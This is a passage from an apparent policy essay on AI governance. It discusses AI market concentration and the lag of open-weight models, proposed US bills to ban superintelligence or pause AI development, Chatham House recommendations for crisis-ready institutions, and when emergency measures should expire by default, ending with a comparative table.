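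Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,770, well into the highly concentrated range.

But customers of these companies could switch to downloadable models. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the closed laboratories' best public models. A business that fell out with its supplier could therefore run a model about as good as the one it paid for in September. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

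The comparison has limits. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models. A three-month gap would also matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development.

A few companies also decide whether the competition continues. Nobody can recall the weights Moonshot has already published, but the company could stop publishing new ones, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest top model, released in November. If companies stopped publishing weights, the old models would stay available but become less useful every month. The three-month lag is good evidence that the closed laboratories had not locked in their position by December 2026, but weaker evidence about their position in 2030.

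### Proposals for permanent bodies

Several bills in Congress would create new AI institutions, but none has become law. The most ambitious is the bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development, and create a cabinet-level agency to monitor models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

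In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called the ban permanent and the pause temporary. But the pause would last until the new agency was running and had set clear rules and review procedures. Without another vote in Congress, a president could prolong the pause by leaving the agency without a head, or end it by approving weak rules within months.

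The definition of superintelligence could also create opponents. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason magazine argued in November 2026 that this would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, the ban would burden a very large number of users, and visible burdens of this kind helped to end wartime price controls and lockdowns.

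Sanders had used a similar default in March in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop new data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Opponents of such a law would have a reason to compromise, because they could not end the moratorium by waiting, but supporters of the moratorium would have a reason to block any compromise.

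Another bill would start a programme to evaluate advanced AI at the Department of Energy within 90 days and end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A separate bill to create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence has been with a House committee since June, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 9323*. A department would probably be harder to remove than a programme with an end date, especially because, unlike with mass unemployment, there is no point after which everybody would agree that the danger from superintelligence had passed.

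### Preparing institutions before a crisis

Some people want institutions that last, and see a crisis as the best chance to build them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, argues that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible for now because the United States and China each want an advantage, international bodies cannot enforce much, and companies hold most of the relevant information. A serious AI crisis could briefly weaken resistance to such rules, and countries without a plan would then have to accept someone else's.

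The evidence comes mainly from three cases. When the 2008 financial crisis hit, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act quickly, and the Financial Stability Board, created afterwards, still operates. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then strengthened its own cyber defences, but little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction. Covid was by far the largest of the three, but Chatham House finds that it left few lasting international arrangements because governments disputed the virus's origins, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

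Three cases, which the researchers chose for their differences, cannot establish what makes governance last, but they fit the idea that crises speed up the development of institutions that already exist. The cryptography episode also fits, since the companies turned to a government they already worked with on testing. According to the paper, durable arrangements can also be unfair. Poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little say in the rules that followed, and they still live with those rules.

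Chatham House therefore recommends drafting treaties in advance. Its model is an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had fully drafted the amendment years before countries adopted it in 2016. Chatham House also wants national AI safety institutes to gain formal roles in a crisis, and developers to build in ways to shut a model down. Governments would prepare emergency powers, including powers to demand data and impose temporary restrictions, that take effect automatically under specified conditions.

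Drafting the rules in advance partly answers Vermeule's objection to Ackerman, because the people who write them are not yet frightened. But Chatham House lists only scrutiny, limits set by courts, and transparency as safeguards for the emergency powers, not an end date. A power that starts automatically and continues until somebody decides to end it has the same default rule that kept Roosevelt's 1933 banking emergency in force for forty years.

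Whether a measure should persist by default depends on whether it would be worse to lose it while it is still needed or to keep it when it is not. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a measure is still needed on its end date. If it lapses when needed, the country loses 20 units before parliament restores it a year later, so the expected loss from lapse is 6. If it continues when not needed, the country loses 2 units a year. With a 3% annual chance of repeal, it lasts 33 years on average, so the expected loss from continuation is 0.7 × 66, or about 46, and lapse is the better default. Now suppose that a lapse when the measure is needed also brings a 20% chance of a disaster in which the country loses 1,000 units. The expected loss from lapse rises by 60 to 66, and continuation becomes the better default.

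Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon seems to fit the second case, because the tests are cheap and the harm could be irreversible. A power to decide who may use the best models needs an end date even if the danger is real, because its holders could use it to stay in office, so keeping it too long might also be irreversible. The Chatham House package contains both kinds of measure, so a single default would not suit it.

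| Arrangement | Who could end it | If nobody acts | Who owns the assets | Who depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Congress | Lapses on 11 December 2026 | Mostly private companies | Defence, energy and mineral firms |
| Private export orders on AI models | Commerce Department, or Congress by changing the 2018 law | The power continues | The laboratories | Officials who want a fast tool |
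| Model review before release | The president | Continues | Laboratories own the models, the NSA holds the benchmarks | Partners with early access |
| Secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses | The companies, unless the government classifies the findings | Continues until someone publishes | The companies and the government hold the findings | Everyone still using the older cryptography |
| French algorithmic video | Parliament | Ends on 31 December 2030 | Towns and transport operators own many cameras | Police and event organisers |
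| ImmigrationOS | The agency or Congress | The contract runs out | Palantir owns the software, the agency its records | Immigration officers |
| Anthropic founders' vote | The founders | Ends after 90 days with fewer than three | The founders' holding company | The founders |
| Anthropic's trust | Whoever can amend its terms | Continues | Shareholders own the company | People who rely on its oversight |
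| OpenAI Foundation's control | The foundation, with two attorneys general watching | Continues | The foundation, Microsoft and other investors | The foundation's charitable work |
| Zuckerberg's control of Meta | Zuckerberg | Continues, perhaps under a successor | Zuckerberg and other shareholders | Zuckerberg |
| Nvidia's lead in chips | Customers and rival chipmakers | Fades unless Nvidia keeps winning orders | Buyers own the chips, Nvidia the designs | Developers who write for its chips |
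| Closed laboratories' lead in models | Rivals, including publishers of open weights | Fades within months | The laboratories | Businesses built on their models |
| Proposed pause on advanced AI | The new agency, by setting rules, or Congress | Continues | The laboratories | Supporters of a ban |
| Proposed data centre moratorium | Congress | Continues | Data centre companies | Owners of existing data centres |
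| Proposed evaluation programme | Congress | Ends after seven years | The Department of Energy | Programme staff and policymakers |
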